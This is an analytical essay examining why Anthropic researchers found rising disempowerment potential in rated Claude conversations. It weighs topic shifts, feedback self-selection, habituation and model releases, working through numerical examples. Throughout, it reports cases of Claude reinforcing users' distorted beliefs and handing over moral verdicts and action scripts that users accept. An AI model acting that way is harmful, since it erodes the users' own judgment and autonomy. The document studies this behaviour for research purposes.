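The overall rate rises by 1.45 points. The share of conversations in high-risk domains grows by 10 points, which adds 0.75 points at their average rate of 7.5%. The share in other domains falls by 10 points, which subtracts 0.05 points at their rate of 0.5%. The change in topics therefore accounts for 0.70 points, slightly less than half of the rise. The remaining 0.75 points come from a 3-point increase in the rate within high-risk domains, which have an average share of 25%.

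That fraction depends partly on a convention. If only the topics' shares of conversations had changed, the overall rate would have risen by 0.55 points, and if only the rates within topics had changed, by 0.60. These add up to 1.15 points of the 1.45-point rise. The other 0.30 points arise because high-risk topics became more common while conversations about them also became riskier. The formula divides this amount equally between the two parts. Assigning all of it to the change in rates would lower the contribution of topics to 38%, and assigning all of it to the change in shares would raise it to 59%.

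With the rates in this example fixed at 6% and 0.5%, the high-risk share would have to grow from 20% to about 49% for a change in topics alone to double the overall rate.

### What changed within the domains

Sharma and colleagues sorted the conversations in the feedback sample into 20 domains, compared with 11 in December, and looked more closely at the six with the highest rates of disempowerment potential. Rates were highest in mental health and psychology and in personal relationships.

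All six high-risk domains grew as a share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Software development remained the largest domain, but its share shrank. Sharma and colleagues accept that this shift may partly explain the overall increase.

The rates of disempowerment potential and amplifying factors also rose within the high-risk domains, in a similar pattern to the full sample. If only the topics had changed, the rate within each domain would have stayed flat.

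A shift in conversations among the six domains is unlikely to explain the rise. The main chart combines all six, so the combined rate could rise if mental health grew faster than the other five, even if the rate in each domain stayed the same. However, Anthropic describes the direction as consistent across domains, and the correlations discussed below also suggest that rates rose in the individual high-risk domains.

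Sharma and colleagues do not report how much of the rise came from changes in topics and how much from changes in the rates within topics. They chart the monthly share of every domain and the monthly rates in the six high-risk ones, but dividing the rise between the two causes is complicated because domains overlap. A conversation about the legal costs of a divorce might fall under both relationships and law, so the simple formula would count it twice. The researchers could avoid this by giving each conversation one main domain or by treating each combination of domains as a separate category.

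Comparing relative increases would give a rougher answer. In the invented example, the rate rises by 50% within high-risk domains and by 91% overall, which would suggest that the change in topics contributed a lot. If both rates had risen by about the same proportion, it would probably have contributed little. Sharma and colleagues call the two trends similar but don't give the percentages.

### Topics can also change within a domain

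A domain can contain very different conversations. "Personal relationships" could cover a request for birthday present ideas and a long discussion about whether to leave an abusive partner. Suppose that 70% of conversations in this domain are light and have a 2% rate of disempowerment potential, while 30% concern serious conflicts and have a 15% rate. The rate for the whole domain would be 5.9%. If serious conflicts grew to half of the conversations, the domain's rate would rise to 8.5%, although neither kind of conversation had become riskier.

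Under the formula, that increase would count towards the rate part, even though a change in topics caused it. The rate part may therefore overstate how much conversations on the same subject changed. Finer categories reduce this problem, and the 20 domains help somewhat, for instance by separating mental health from other healthcare. But each domain is still so broad that a shift towards heavier subjects within it could go unnoticed.

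Such shifts could explain the whole rise only if they happened in several domains at once. A common cause, such as more users in distress, could have produced them, and vulnerability did rise in the feedback sample. So the evidence rules out a move from low-risk to high-risk domains as the only cause, but not a broader change in what people brought to Claude.

### Popular domains and risky domains

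Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a domain's rate of disempowerment potential tended to be higher in months when the domain was more popular. For each domain, they calculated Pearson's correlation coefficient between its monthly share of rated conversations and its monthly rate of moderate or severe potential. The coefficient is 1 if the monthly points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

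| Domain | Correlation between popularity and rate |
|---|---|
| Mental health and psychology | 0.921 |
| Professional and career development | 0.909 |
| Healthcare, medicine and wellness | 0.869 |
| Other | 0.856 |
| Personal relationships and social | 0.829 |
| Creative writing and design | 0.472 |
| Education and research | −0.450 |
| Software development | −0.916 |
| Marketing and communications | −0.938 |

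The researchers wanted to know whether users prefer conversations with disempowerment potential. If they do, a new model that makes conversations about mental health more disempowering might lead more people to start using Claude for mental health. The positive correlations in the high-risk domains are consistent with this.

They are weak evidence for it, though, because any two series that both rise over time will be correlated. Suppose a domain's popularity and its rate each have a correlation of 0.95 with time, and their other fluctuations are unrelated. The correlation between them will be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If one rises and the other falls, it will be about −0.90. These values are very close to those for mental health and software development, and they require no connection between popularity and risk.

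The usual threshold for statistical significance with 14 months of data, a correlation of about 0.53, assumes that each month is independent of the one before, which isn't true of a steady trend. The "Other" category's correlation of 0.856 is a reason to be cautious about high correlations here, since it is hard to see why users would be drawn to miscellaneous topics because of their disempowerment potential.

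A better test would compare month-to-month changes. If the rate for mental health jumped in the same months as the topic's popularity, and stopped rising when its popularity did, a shared upward trend could not easily explain the match. Sharma and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Another problem the paper points out is that a domain's popularity is relative to that of other domains. Users might dislike disempowering conversations in every domain, but less in some than in others. If models became more disempowering everywhere, the domains where users minded least would lose the fewest users and seem to become more popular.

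For example, suppose there are 20 conversations about relationships and 80 about everything else. The relationship conversations then fall to 19 and the others to 64. The share about relationships rises from 20% to 23%, although there are fewer of them. The correlation would be positive even though users had reacted against the change.

The correlations are more useful for checking whether rates rose within individual domains. Mental health, for example, became more popular over the period and had higher rates in months when it was more popular, so its rate must have tended to rise too.

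Software development's share of conversations was falling, and its rate of disempowerment potential was higher in the months when its share was lower. If the correlation between its share and time was −0.9, the correlation between its rate and time must have been at least 0.65. Disempowerment potential therefore probably became more common even in conversations about software, though from a very low level.

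This is further evidence against a simple change in topics, but it could partly reflect a change within the domain. If programmers did more of their routine coding elsewhere, a larger share of the remaining software conversations would also cover other subjects. For example, a user might ask for help with an app and then discuss whether to leave a business partner.

### What people were using chatbots for

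Other studies of chatbot use offer a rough check on whether topics also shifted outside the conversations that people chose to rate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a representative sample of conversations, messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use by the summer of 2025. Work messages also increased, but more slowly.

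This makes a similar shift on Claude plausible, but "unrelated to work" is much broader than the high-risk domains and includes recipes, homework and questions about what to buy. Only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

The trend also varies between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the balance between work and other uses has been stable since mid-2024. But other uses include coursework, so personal conversations can grow while the work share stays the same. They grew relative to work and coursework in all four countries. Health and wellness was a leading personal use in every country, and it is one of the riskier topics in the Claude data.

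For Claude itself, the best comparison is Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that match conversations to job tasks. According to Anthropic, computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, made up around 37–40% of conversations from December 2024. Anthropic (2026) found in its January report that these tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations had fallen from a peak of 40% in March 2025 to 34% in November.

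Part of the rise may be due to programmers moving to other Anthropic products. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was continuing to shift from Claude.ai to its developer interface, where the coding tool Claude Code accounts for a large share of use. When programmers move, Claude.ai loses their low-risk conversations, so the percentage of its conversations with disempowerment potential rises even if the number of such conversations stays the same.

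A six-point fall in coding's share of conversations would have a fairly small effect. If coding drops from 40% to 34% of conversations, everything else grows from 60% to 66%, an increase of one-tenth. If coding conversations never show disempowerment potential, and the other topics keep the same rates and grow in proportion, the overall rate would also rise by one-tenth, for example from 3% to 3.3%.

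The other topics did not grow in proportion, and much of the growth was in education. Anthropic found that educational tasks rose from 9% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025 to about 12% by August and 15% in November. In the December sample, fewer than 1% of conversations about education and careers showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so replacing coding with schoolwork would barely change the overall rate. The categories in the two studies do not match exactly, but the Economic Index shows little sign of a shift on Claude.ai large enough to explain a big increase.

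A measure based on job tasks could have missed a change in topics, because job tasks describe a conversation about a divorce poorly. Anthropic first measured personal use in November 2025, when it made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, so there is no 2024 figure to compare it with. By February 2026 personal use had reached 42%, partly because many casual users had signed up and partly because some students were on holiday. Each figure comes from a sample of about a week, so school holidays can affect it. Anthropic (2026) later sampled continuously and found that personal use spikes on weekends.

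That increase came after the study period, but it suggests that the mix of topics can change within a few months. Personal use is also an imperfect guide to disempowerment potential, because the personal queries that Anthropic singled out as growing were about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance, which rarely involve the kinds of judgments relevant to the study.

The Economic Index also covers Claude.ai conversations in general, whereas the feedback sample contains only those that users rated. Topics could have shifted much more in the feedback sample than in Claude.ai conversations overall if programmers rated fewer of their conversations, or if people discussing personal problems rated more of theirs. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility when they describe the decline of software development as a topic.

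## Whether the people giving feedback changed

The feedback sample contains only conversations that users chose to rate, so it could show a rise in disempowerment potential even if ordinary use of Claude stayed the same.

In any month:

rate in the sample = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the share of all Claude.ai conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, a is the chance that a user rates one of these conversations, and b is the chance that a user rates any other conversation. Suppose p stays at 1%. If users are twice as likely to rate these conversations as others, their share of the sample is about 2%. If users become four times as likely to rate them, the share rises to about 4%, even though nobody uses Claude differently.

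Every full month contributes the same number of conversations to the sample, so if users rated half as many coding conversations as before, other conversations would take their place.

Users probably rate some kinds of conversation much more often than others. The screener passed 21.6% of rated conversations and 7% of the December conversations. If ordinary use was similar in both periods, this suggests that users were about three and a half times as likely to rate a conversation that would pass the screener as one that it would exclude. But this difference would have to grow to create a rise.

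### Who rates chatbot answers

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about the feedback they gave. Daily users were more likely than others to click thumbs up or thumbs down, though the association was weak. Respondents who had not used any of the feedback features most often said they didn't know about them. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to help develop the system, say how it handled their particular task or report a fault. Social and ethical concerns were their least common motive.

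These respondents were early adopters, and more than three-quarters were under 35. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited them through social media, developer forums and a paid survey site, and warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users or even those who give feedback. But the survey suggests how a group of raters could change. If Claude's heaviest users were mostly programmers in 2024 but included more people who talked to Claude about their lives by late 2025, the newcomers would supply a growing share of the ratings.

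Self-selection can greatly distort an average. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a commercial system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, while a corrected estimate was 83%. They tested several corrections on simulated ratings, using a stand-in for the true quality. Methods that had little outside information about how often users give ratings were off by 22 to 33 percentage points. With rough information about this, their best method was off by 4 to 13 points.

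These error sizes don't carry over to the Claude sample, because their simulated users mostly complain, while about 80% of the Claude ratings are thumbs up. The Claude sample still has the same underlying problem, since ratings alone can't separate a change in conversations from a change in who rates them. Morandi and Viswanathan weight each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of rated ones. Anthropic could try something similar for any month in which it kept topic statistics on ordinary use, but this would not correct for a change in who rates conversations on the same topic.

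### More vulnerable people giving ratings

Sharma and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the steep rise in vulnerability: people may have been in more difficulty, they may have become more willing to talk about it, or more vulnerable people may have begun to give ratings. They think the first is unlikely because they would not expect vulnerability in the general population to follow a clear trend, but they can't rule out any of the three.

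The rise could reflect a change in who gives feedback, even if ordinary use stayed the same. For example, someone whose marriage is ending might talk to Claude every night for a year but rate nothing at first, perhaps because giving feedback shares the whole conversation with Anthropic. If they later start clicking thumbs up, the sample gains a vulnerable user and quite possibly a conversation with disempowerment potential.

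A moderate influx of vulnerable raters would not double the overall rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that vulnerable raters' share of rated conversations grew from 2% to 4%, and that 25% of their conversations had moderate or severe potential, compared with 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate would rise from 2.46% to 2.92%, an increase of about 19%. The increase would be larger if the new raters also included people who were not vulnerable but often asked Claude for moral verdicts.

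The most direct check would be to follow people who gave ratings throughout the year and see whether their conversations changed. That would be difficult with this data because Anthropic unlinks feedback from user accounts before using it.

### Changes to the privacy terms and the button

New privacy terms could also have changed who gave ratings. Anthropic revised its terms in late August 2025, effective 25 September. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that the company would now use conversations to train its models unless users opted out. Previously, users had to opt in. Anthropic also applied a new five-year retention period to feedback.

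These changes came too late to explain the acceleration around June. They may have made some users warier of sharing private conversations, which would have lowered the autumn figures for disempowerment potential. The retention period is unlikely to have affected the trend, since it removes conversations by age, not by subject.

A more visible feedback button could bring in users who had not noticed it before. Sharma and colleagues don't mention any redesign of Claude's button, though Cooper and Zafiroglu report that by May 2024 ChatGPT had replaced the empty text box in its feedback form with a list of complaint categories. But a redesign that reached everyone at once would not easily explain an increase that continued all summer.

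### Fewer complaints about basic failures

The raters could also have stayed the same while their reasons for clicking changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improved, users had fewer basic failures to complain about, so conversations with disempowerment potential made up a larger share of the remaining feedback. For example, a programmer who clicked thumbs down in 2024 because Claude's code didn't run might not click anything a year later, when the code runs. They also give better models as a possible reason why software development's share of rated conversations fell.

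If complaints became rarer, the positivity rate (the share of rated conversations that received a thumbs up) should have risen, and it did.

| Month | Positivity rate | Month | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 75.7% | May 2025 | 81.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.4% | June 2025 | 82.3% |
| December 2024 | 72.8% | July 2025 | 83.7% |
| January 2025 | 77.1% | August 2025 | 83.5% |
| February 2025 | 79.4% | September 2025 | 81.2% |
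| March 2025 | 80.8% | October 2025 | 83.7% |
| April 2025 | 81.7% | November 2025 (partial) | 83.6% |

A simple example shows how much this could have contributed. Of every 1,000 conversations that users rated in October 2024, 757 received a thumbs up and 243 a thumbs down. If the only change was the loss of thumbs-down ratings for conversations without disempowerment potential, the total would have to fall by about 9.5%, to about 905, for the positivity rate to reach 83.6%. Conversations with disempowerment potential would then make up a share about 1.10 times as large, so a rate of 2% would become 2.2%.

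Even the largest gap in the table, between December 2024 and July 2025, would give a factor of only 1.15.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because feedback became more positive mostly before May 2025, while disempowerment potential rose mostly afterward. Under the same assumptions, the loss of complaints would have raised the rate by about 8% between October 2024 and May 2025, but by only about 3% between May and November.

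The calculation could still understate the effect, because it assumes that the number of thumbs up stayed constant. A user impressed by a working spreadsheet formula might have clicked thumbs up in 2024 but taken the same answer for granted a year later. If thumbs up and thumbs down for routine tasks fell in the same proportion, the positivity rate would barely change, and the published figures would not show the drop in feedback.

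### What it would take to double the rate

Suppose the rate doubled from 2% to 4%. Out of 1,000 rated conversations at the start, 20 have moderate or severe potential and 980 do not. If the 20 stay and selection alone causes the rise, the other 980 must fall to 480, or by about half. The rate would also reach about 4% if the 980 stayed and the number with moderate or severe potential grew to 41.

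A drop in thumbs-down ratings could not by itself explain the rise in disempowerment potential. Even if every thumbs down for a conversation without disempowerment potential had disappeared after October 2024, the rate would have risen from 2% to only about 2.6%.

For the rate to double and the positivity rate to match 83.6%, the remaining 500 conversations would have to include about 418 thumbs up and 82 thumbs down. Thumbs up would have to fall by 45%, from 757, and thumbs down by about two-thirds, from 243. These falls are relative to the number of rated conversations with disempowerment potential, so the actual number of ratings could have grown throughout. Programmers moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code may account for part of such a shift, but the shift would have to be very large.

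Rates rose within the high-risk domains too, so to explain the increase, users would also have had to become more selective about which of their personal conversations they rated. This is possible. Someone who asks for a list of breathing exercises may stop rating the answer, while someone who has spent an hour discussing their mother still does. But an improvement in Claude's code would not be enough to explain that change.

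Anthropic could partly test whether the people giving feedback changed by calculating the trend separately for conversations with a thumbs up. If the overall rate rose only because users complained less, the rate among these conversations would have stayed flat. Anthropic would need to compare the number of ratings on each topic with the number of conversations on that topic to find out whether users also stopped giving thumbs up for routine tasks.

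### How users rated conversations with disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues also compared the ratings of these conversations with those of the whole feedback sample, in which 79.8% received a thumbs up. For all three types of distortion, the rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential. It was also higher among conversations with signs of actualized reality distortion, but substantially lower among those with actualized value judgment or action distortion. Sharma and colleagues considered adjusting for topic but found consistent patterns across all domains.

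The positivity rate covers only people who gave feedback, so it doesn't show how likely users were to give it. Satisfied users may well have given feedback more often, for example when Claude seemed to confirm their suspicions about a colleague. The feedback sample would then contain too many of these conversations.

This could also exaggerate a real increase. Suppose the share of all conversations with disempowerment potential rose from 1% to 1.5%, while users went from 2 times to 2.7 times as likely to rate these conversations as other ones. The rate in the sample would double from about 2% to about 4%, although the real rate rose by only 50%.

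Timing may explain part of the higher positivity rate of conversations with disempowerment potential. Both positivity and disempowerment potential rose over the year, so these conversations are concentrated in months when users gave more thumbs up overall. If the rate of disempowerment potential was 2% until May 2025 and 4% afterwards, and these conversations received the same ratings as others in every month, their positivity rate over the whole period would still be about 0.9 points above the baseline. A comparison within each month would remove this effect, but Sharma and colleagues describe only a comparison with the overall baseline.

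Conversation length could have a similar effect. A conversation often needs several requests for guidance to be rated moderate, and a user who dislikes the first answer is less likely to ask again. The users who reach that rating would then be mostly satisfied ones, even if Claude's directive tone had driven many others away.

The higher ratings therefore don't show that users prefer to be disempowered. Sharma and colleagues note that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. Someone who gives a thumbs up to a well-written message for an ex-partner may like the writing, and might have been equally happy if Claude had first asked what they wanted to say. Futurism overstated the evidence when it reported that users are more likely to be satisfied when their beliefs are being distorted.

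The way actualized cases are counted also helps explain the low ratings for actualized value judgment and action distortion. Actualized action distortion counts only if the user has already expressed regret or something similar, so these users were unhappy before they clicked. Anthropic's summary says that users tend to rate conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on Claude's output, but that finding leaves out people who sent Claude's message and were pleased with the result. Users who still held a false belief that Claude had supported, as most did in the December examples of actualized reality distortion, had little reason to click thumbs down.

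## Whether people began using Claude differently

Disempowerment potential could also have risen because people used Claude differently, whether or not they changed how they rated it. Sharma and colleagues consider whether Claude attracted different people, whether its users' lives became harder, and whether users became more willing to disclose problems and ask for advice.

### Harder lives or different people

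Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that the rise happened because people's lives got harder. They cite no figures for this, but it is reasonable to assume that vulnerability in the general population had no clear trend. Divorce, debt and illness are common every year, and something unusual would have to happen for them to become much more common within a few months.

The argument is about the general population, but Claude's users are not a random sample of it. If Claude attracted more people who were already ill or lonely, the average user would be worse off even if no one's circumstances had changed.

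Claude's users did not seem unusually unhappy in the year after the study. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that just under 70% of respondents described their life as going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public. But the survey can't show whether users were better off in 2024, and the overall figure could hide a growing minority in serious difficulty.

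A change in the user base could raise the overall rate without anyone changing their habits. The invented figures below compare this possibility with a change in habits. In both cases, new users supply half of the conversations by the end of the year.

| | Rate among long-standing users | Rate among new users | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 2% | none yet | 2% |
| End of the year, if Claude attracted different people | 2% | 6% | 4% |
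| End of the year, if everyone's habits changed | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If new users supplied half the conversations, their rate would have to be three times that of earlier users to double the overall rate. If they supplied a quarter, it would have to be five times as high. Differences in topic could produce such gaps, for example if new users mostly discussed relationships and earlier users mostly wrote code, but they wouldn't explain why rates also rose within the high-risk domains. For that, new users would have to approach the same subjects differently, perhaps by asking whether to leave a partner when earlier users had asked how couples counselling works.

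The clearest signs of a broader user base come from after the study period. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai use between Anthropic's January and March 2026 reports, but this doesn't show that use was already broadening in the summer of 2025.

### Why single conversations can't settle the question

Either explanation in the table would produce 40 flagged conversations per thousand, so a researcher with only the transcripts could not tell which was correct. They would also need to know when each user joined and what that user had asked for before. Sharma and colleagues did not have this information because they analysed each conversation in isolation.

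Anthropic's earlier research on emotional support had the same gap. *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (Axios, 2025) reports that the researchers looked at groups of conversations from many users rather than following individuals, which Anthropic acknowledged makes emotional dependency difficult to study.

Transcripts also can't show whether users faced more hardship or just disclosed more of it. Someone might have panic attacks all year but ask Claude only about their taxes in January and mention the attacks in July. The classifier would find no vulnerability in January and moderate vulnerability in July, even though only the user's disclosure had changed.

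Reliance is similarly hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of the December conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. A single conversation rarely shows whether these users lost their friends before turning to Claude or neglected them afterwards.

### How habituation could work

Sharma and colleagues suggest that as people use Claude more, they may become more comfortable being vulnerable or seeking advice. In this form of habituation, a good answer on a small matter leads people to ask about a larger one.

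For example, a user might ask Claude to shorten an email to their landlord. The email works, so they ask for help wording an apology to their sister. Later they ask whether they owe her an apology at all, and eventually whether to see her at Christmas. Each step is small, but the email request has no disempowerment potential, while repeated questions about the sister could lead to a moderate rating.

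Two things could drive this process. The user learns that Claude's answers are helpful, and asking becomes less embarrassing.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, observed something like both after a single conversation. They asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, whichever partner they had chosen.

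Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI preferred an AI for sharing future emotional experiences, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap came from a shift among the people who had talked to a person, so it is weaker evidence of habituation than it appears. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had preferred an AI beforehand, so the preference for AI rose by only about 2 points in the AI group and fell by about 17 points in the human group. This comparison is rough, because the first question was about the experience people had just recalled and the second was about future ones.

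Even if individuals get used to confiding in Claude, the monthly rate won't necessarily rise, because new users keep arriving. Suppose the number of users doubles every year and nobody leaves. At any moment, half of them joined within the past year, so the average user is no more experienced in December than in January. If people's readiness to ask personal questions depended only on how long they had used Claude, the monthly rate would stay flat. It would rise if growth slowed, or if newcomers were already used to confiding in chatbots, perhaps from using ChatGPT.

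Habituation alone would not easily explain the acceleration around June. People start using Claude on different dates and would grow comfortable with it at different speeds, so habituation should produce a gradual rise. The acceleration might fit if, for example, a large group joined in the spring and had begun to ask for personal advice by the summer.

Anthropic found in its March 2026 report that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks than newer users and were more likely to get successful responses. This is some evidence that people ask for more as they gain experience, but those who signed up early may have differed from later users from the start. The value of a task also doesn't measure how personal it is.

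### Requests for verdicts and scripts

Sharma and colleagues estimated how often users in the December sample asked for verdicts and scripts by having Claude Opus 4.5 categorize summaries of groups of similar conversations. The summaries covered 7,200 conversations with reality distortion potential, 7,883 with value judgment distortion potential and 13,172 with action distortion potential.

In conversations about value judgments, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely disputed the answer. In conversations with action distortion potential, users asked what to say or do and often accepted the result with a word like "perfect". They did not push back often, but they did so more than users who wanted moral verdicts. In conversations involving reality distortion, most users built on beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and few tested them.

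Users could behave this way because they are used to good answers and so have little reason to argue. But the rating instructions also explain part of it. A conversation is usually rated moderate for value judgments because the user keeps asking for them, so most users in that group will have asked by definition. One week of conversations also can't show whether users asked for more judgments, or disputed fewer, than a year earlier.

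People who accept advice from an AI also won't necessarily follow any advice it gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. Some of Claude's users may still have been judging its reasoning and agreed because it seemed sound.

Reality distortion mostly escalated within a conversation, while value judgment and action distortion mostly stayed stable, although a substantial number of action distortion conversations also escalated. Escalation within a conversation does not show that people came to rely on Claude more over the months. A conversation can escalate in an afternoon because each message builds on the previous ones, and the monthly rate would not change if conversations escalated in the same way in 2024 and 2025. Someone could also come to rely on Claude much more through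 a series of stable conversations. For example, they might ask only about the wording of texts in March and about whether to get married in September.

### What commentators made of the rise

Commentators mostly repeated explanations that Anthropic had already offered. The Decoder listed changes in the user base, changes in feedback, and people raising more vulnerable topics because they are more familiar with AI, but it added no evidence favouring any one of them.

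RTTNews' *Daily Use Of AI May Raise Emotional And Psychological Concerns, Study Finds* interpreted the rise as a sign that people were relying on AI more and turning to it for emotional matters. It also presented the analysis of Claude conversations as research into how regular use affects emotional wellbeing over time, and linked it to depressive symptoms. Sharma and colleagues did not follow anyone over time or measure depression, so their data can't support either point.

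The feedback sample shows that conversations changed, but not whether individual people did. It therefore can't confirm that the rise came from habituation, in which people trust AI with more as they use it more.

### Studies that followed the same people

A better test is to follow the same people over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) and *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) report randomized trials in the UK. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial and a study that tracked heavy ChatGPT users. *Wellbeing and AI use* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Claude users.

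| Study | People | Length | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Four weeks of weekday conversations | Enjoyment, attachment, reliance, self-disclosure, wellbeing |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | A 20-minute conversation and a later follow-up | Whether people followed the advice, wellbeing |
| Phang and colleagues, usage data | About 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode | Three months | Emotional cues in conversations |
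| Phang and colleagues, trial | 981 people who completed it | 28 days | Loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence, problematic use |
| Anthropic | 2,192 Claude users, 624 of them twice | March to September 2026 | Life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge, relationships |

None of these studies measured disempowerment potential in 2024–2025. They can show whether habituation is plausible, but not whether it caused the rise.

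Kirk and colleagues found the clearest signs of it. They randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy with versions of the language model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. The emotional group felt more comfortable sharing personal information than the policy group did, and the gap grew from 4.15 points in the first week to 9.26 in the fourth. The emotional group also scored higher on reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, and that gap grew from 7.21 to 10.06 points.

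The gap may have grown because the policy group became less reliant, rather than because the emotional group became more so. But the emotional group's wish for future AI companionship was also 7.5 points stronger at the end of the month. In a separate trial where people had only one conversation, the topic had no clear effect a month later, which suggests that repetition matters.

About 23% of participants became sadder when conversations ended while finding the AI less likeable and engaging. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of dependency. Emotional topics produced about one more case per 23 people than policy topics did. However, the researchers chose the topics, so the trial can't show whether people who begin with practical questions move on to personal ones on their own initiative.

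Shi and colleagues reanalysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial, in which some participants received personal prompts, others received practical ones such as a request for help with budgeting, and the rest could discuss anything. Participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. Confiding in an AI may therefore lead people to confide in it more. Practical help may not lead them to start, which counts against the idea that people who first ask for help with something like an email to a landlord gradually get used to the AI and begin to confide in it. However, a month is a short time to test this.

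The original analysis of that trial also doesn't easily fit a simple account of growing dependence. After controlling for how long people used ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues found less emotional dependence among those with personal prompts than among those who could discuss anything. The heaviest users did become more dependent, but they chose how much to use ChatGPT, so their dependence could have led to the heavy use.

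The ChatGPT usage data come closest to showing what people do when nobody assigns them a topic. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as requests for support or expressions of affection, and fitted a trend for each user with at least 14 days of use. These cues stayed level or became less common for most users, but increased for a small minority. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives caused the increase.

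The decline counts against the idea that most people become more emotionally open the longer they use a chatbot. But these users entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode, so some of the decline may be a return to their usual behavior. People can also ask for verdicts and scripts without showing emotion, so fewer emotional cues doesn't necessarily mean fewer of those requests.

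A small minority of users could still have a large effect on the overall rate. Suppose 5% of users account for 20% of conversations, and the rate of disempowerment potential in those conversations rises from 2% to 12%. The overall rate would double from 2% to 4%, even though the other 95% of users had not changed.

People may not need much time to get used to AI before they act on its advice. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75% of participants reported following GPT-4o's advice after a 20-minute discussion with it about topics such as health, careers or relationships. If most people are this willing after one conversation, a rise over a year would probably depend more on how often they asked for advice than on how readily they followed it. The trial doesn't show whether people ask more often as they gain experience.

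Anthropic found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to Faisal, young adults reported the largest drop in how capable they felt. These results are weak evidence about habituation, because someone can be satisfied with life and still ask Claude to make their decisions. Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey, and their experience may have differed from that of people who dropped out.

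However, the design could be useful for studying disempowerment because Anthropic matched survey answers to data on how each person used Claude. If participants agreed, Anthropic could also rate their conversations for disempowerment potential and see whether it became more common as the same people gained experience. That would test habituation directly, although in 2026 rather than during the rise.

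## Whether new Claude models caused the rise

Disempowerment potential began to rise faster around June 2025, just after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Sharma and colleagues note the timing but say that their data don't support attributing the rise to any model version.

### What Anthropic released and when

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
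| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| March 2025 | Web search for subscribers |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 for subscribers, Claude Sonnet 4 for everyone |
| 27 May 2025 | Test version of voice mode on mobile, with web search for free users at about the same time |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 11 August 2025 | Search of past conversations on some paid plans |
| 11 and 18 September 2025 | Memory of past conversations for Team and Enterprise plans |
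| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 15 October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 23 October 2025 | Memory for Max subscribers, then gradually for Pro |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, and conversations that can continue past the old length limit |

Anthropic's *Release notes* give the dates from August onwards. The date of the May launch comes from MacRumors' *Claude 4 Debuts with Two New Models Focused on Coding and Reasoning* (2025), and the dates of the features that followed come from TechRadar's *Claude AI adds a genuinely useful voice mode to its mobile app* and Engadget's *Anthropic brings web search to free Claude users*. A timeline by ScriptByAI gives the date for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

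Memory can't explain the acceleration around June, because it first arrived in September and free users didn't get it until March 2026. The change that allowed longer conversations also came too late, on 24 November. Since then, Claude has summarized earlier messages when a conversation approaches the length limit, so most conversations can continue indefinitely. That could have affected the December sample, but at most the last few days of the feedback sample.

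The effects of the changes in May are harder to separate. Voice mode and free web search arrived within a week of the new models, and Anthropic made its coding tool, Claude Code, widely available on the day the models launched. Any of these could have raised the rate of disempowerment potential without a change in how Claude answers. People may talk about more personal things aloud than they would type, and when programmers moved to Claude Code, their low-risk conversations no longer counted toward the rate.

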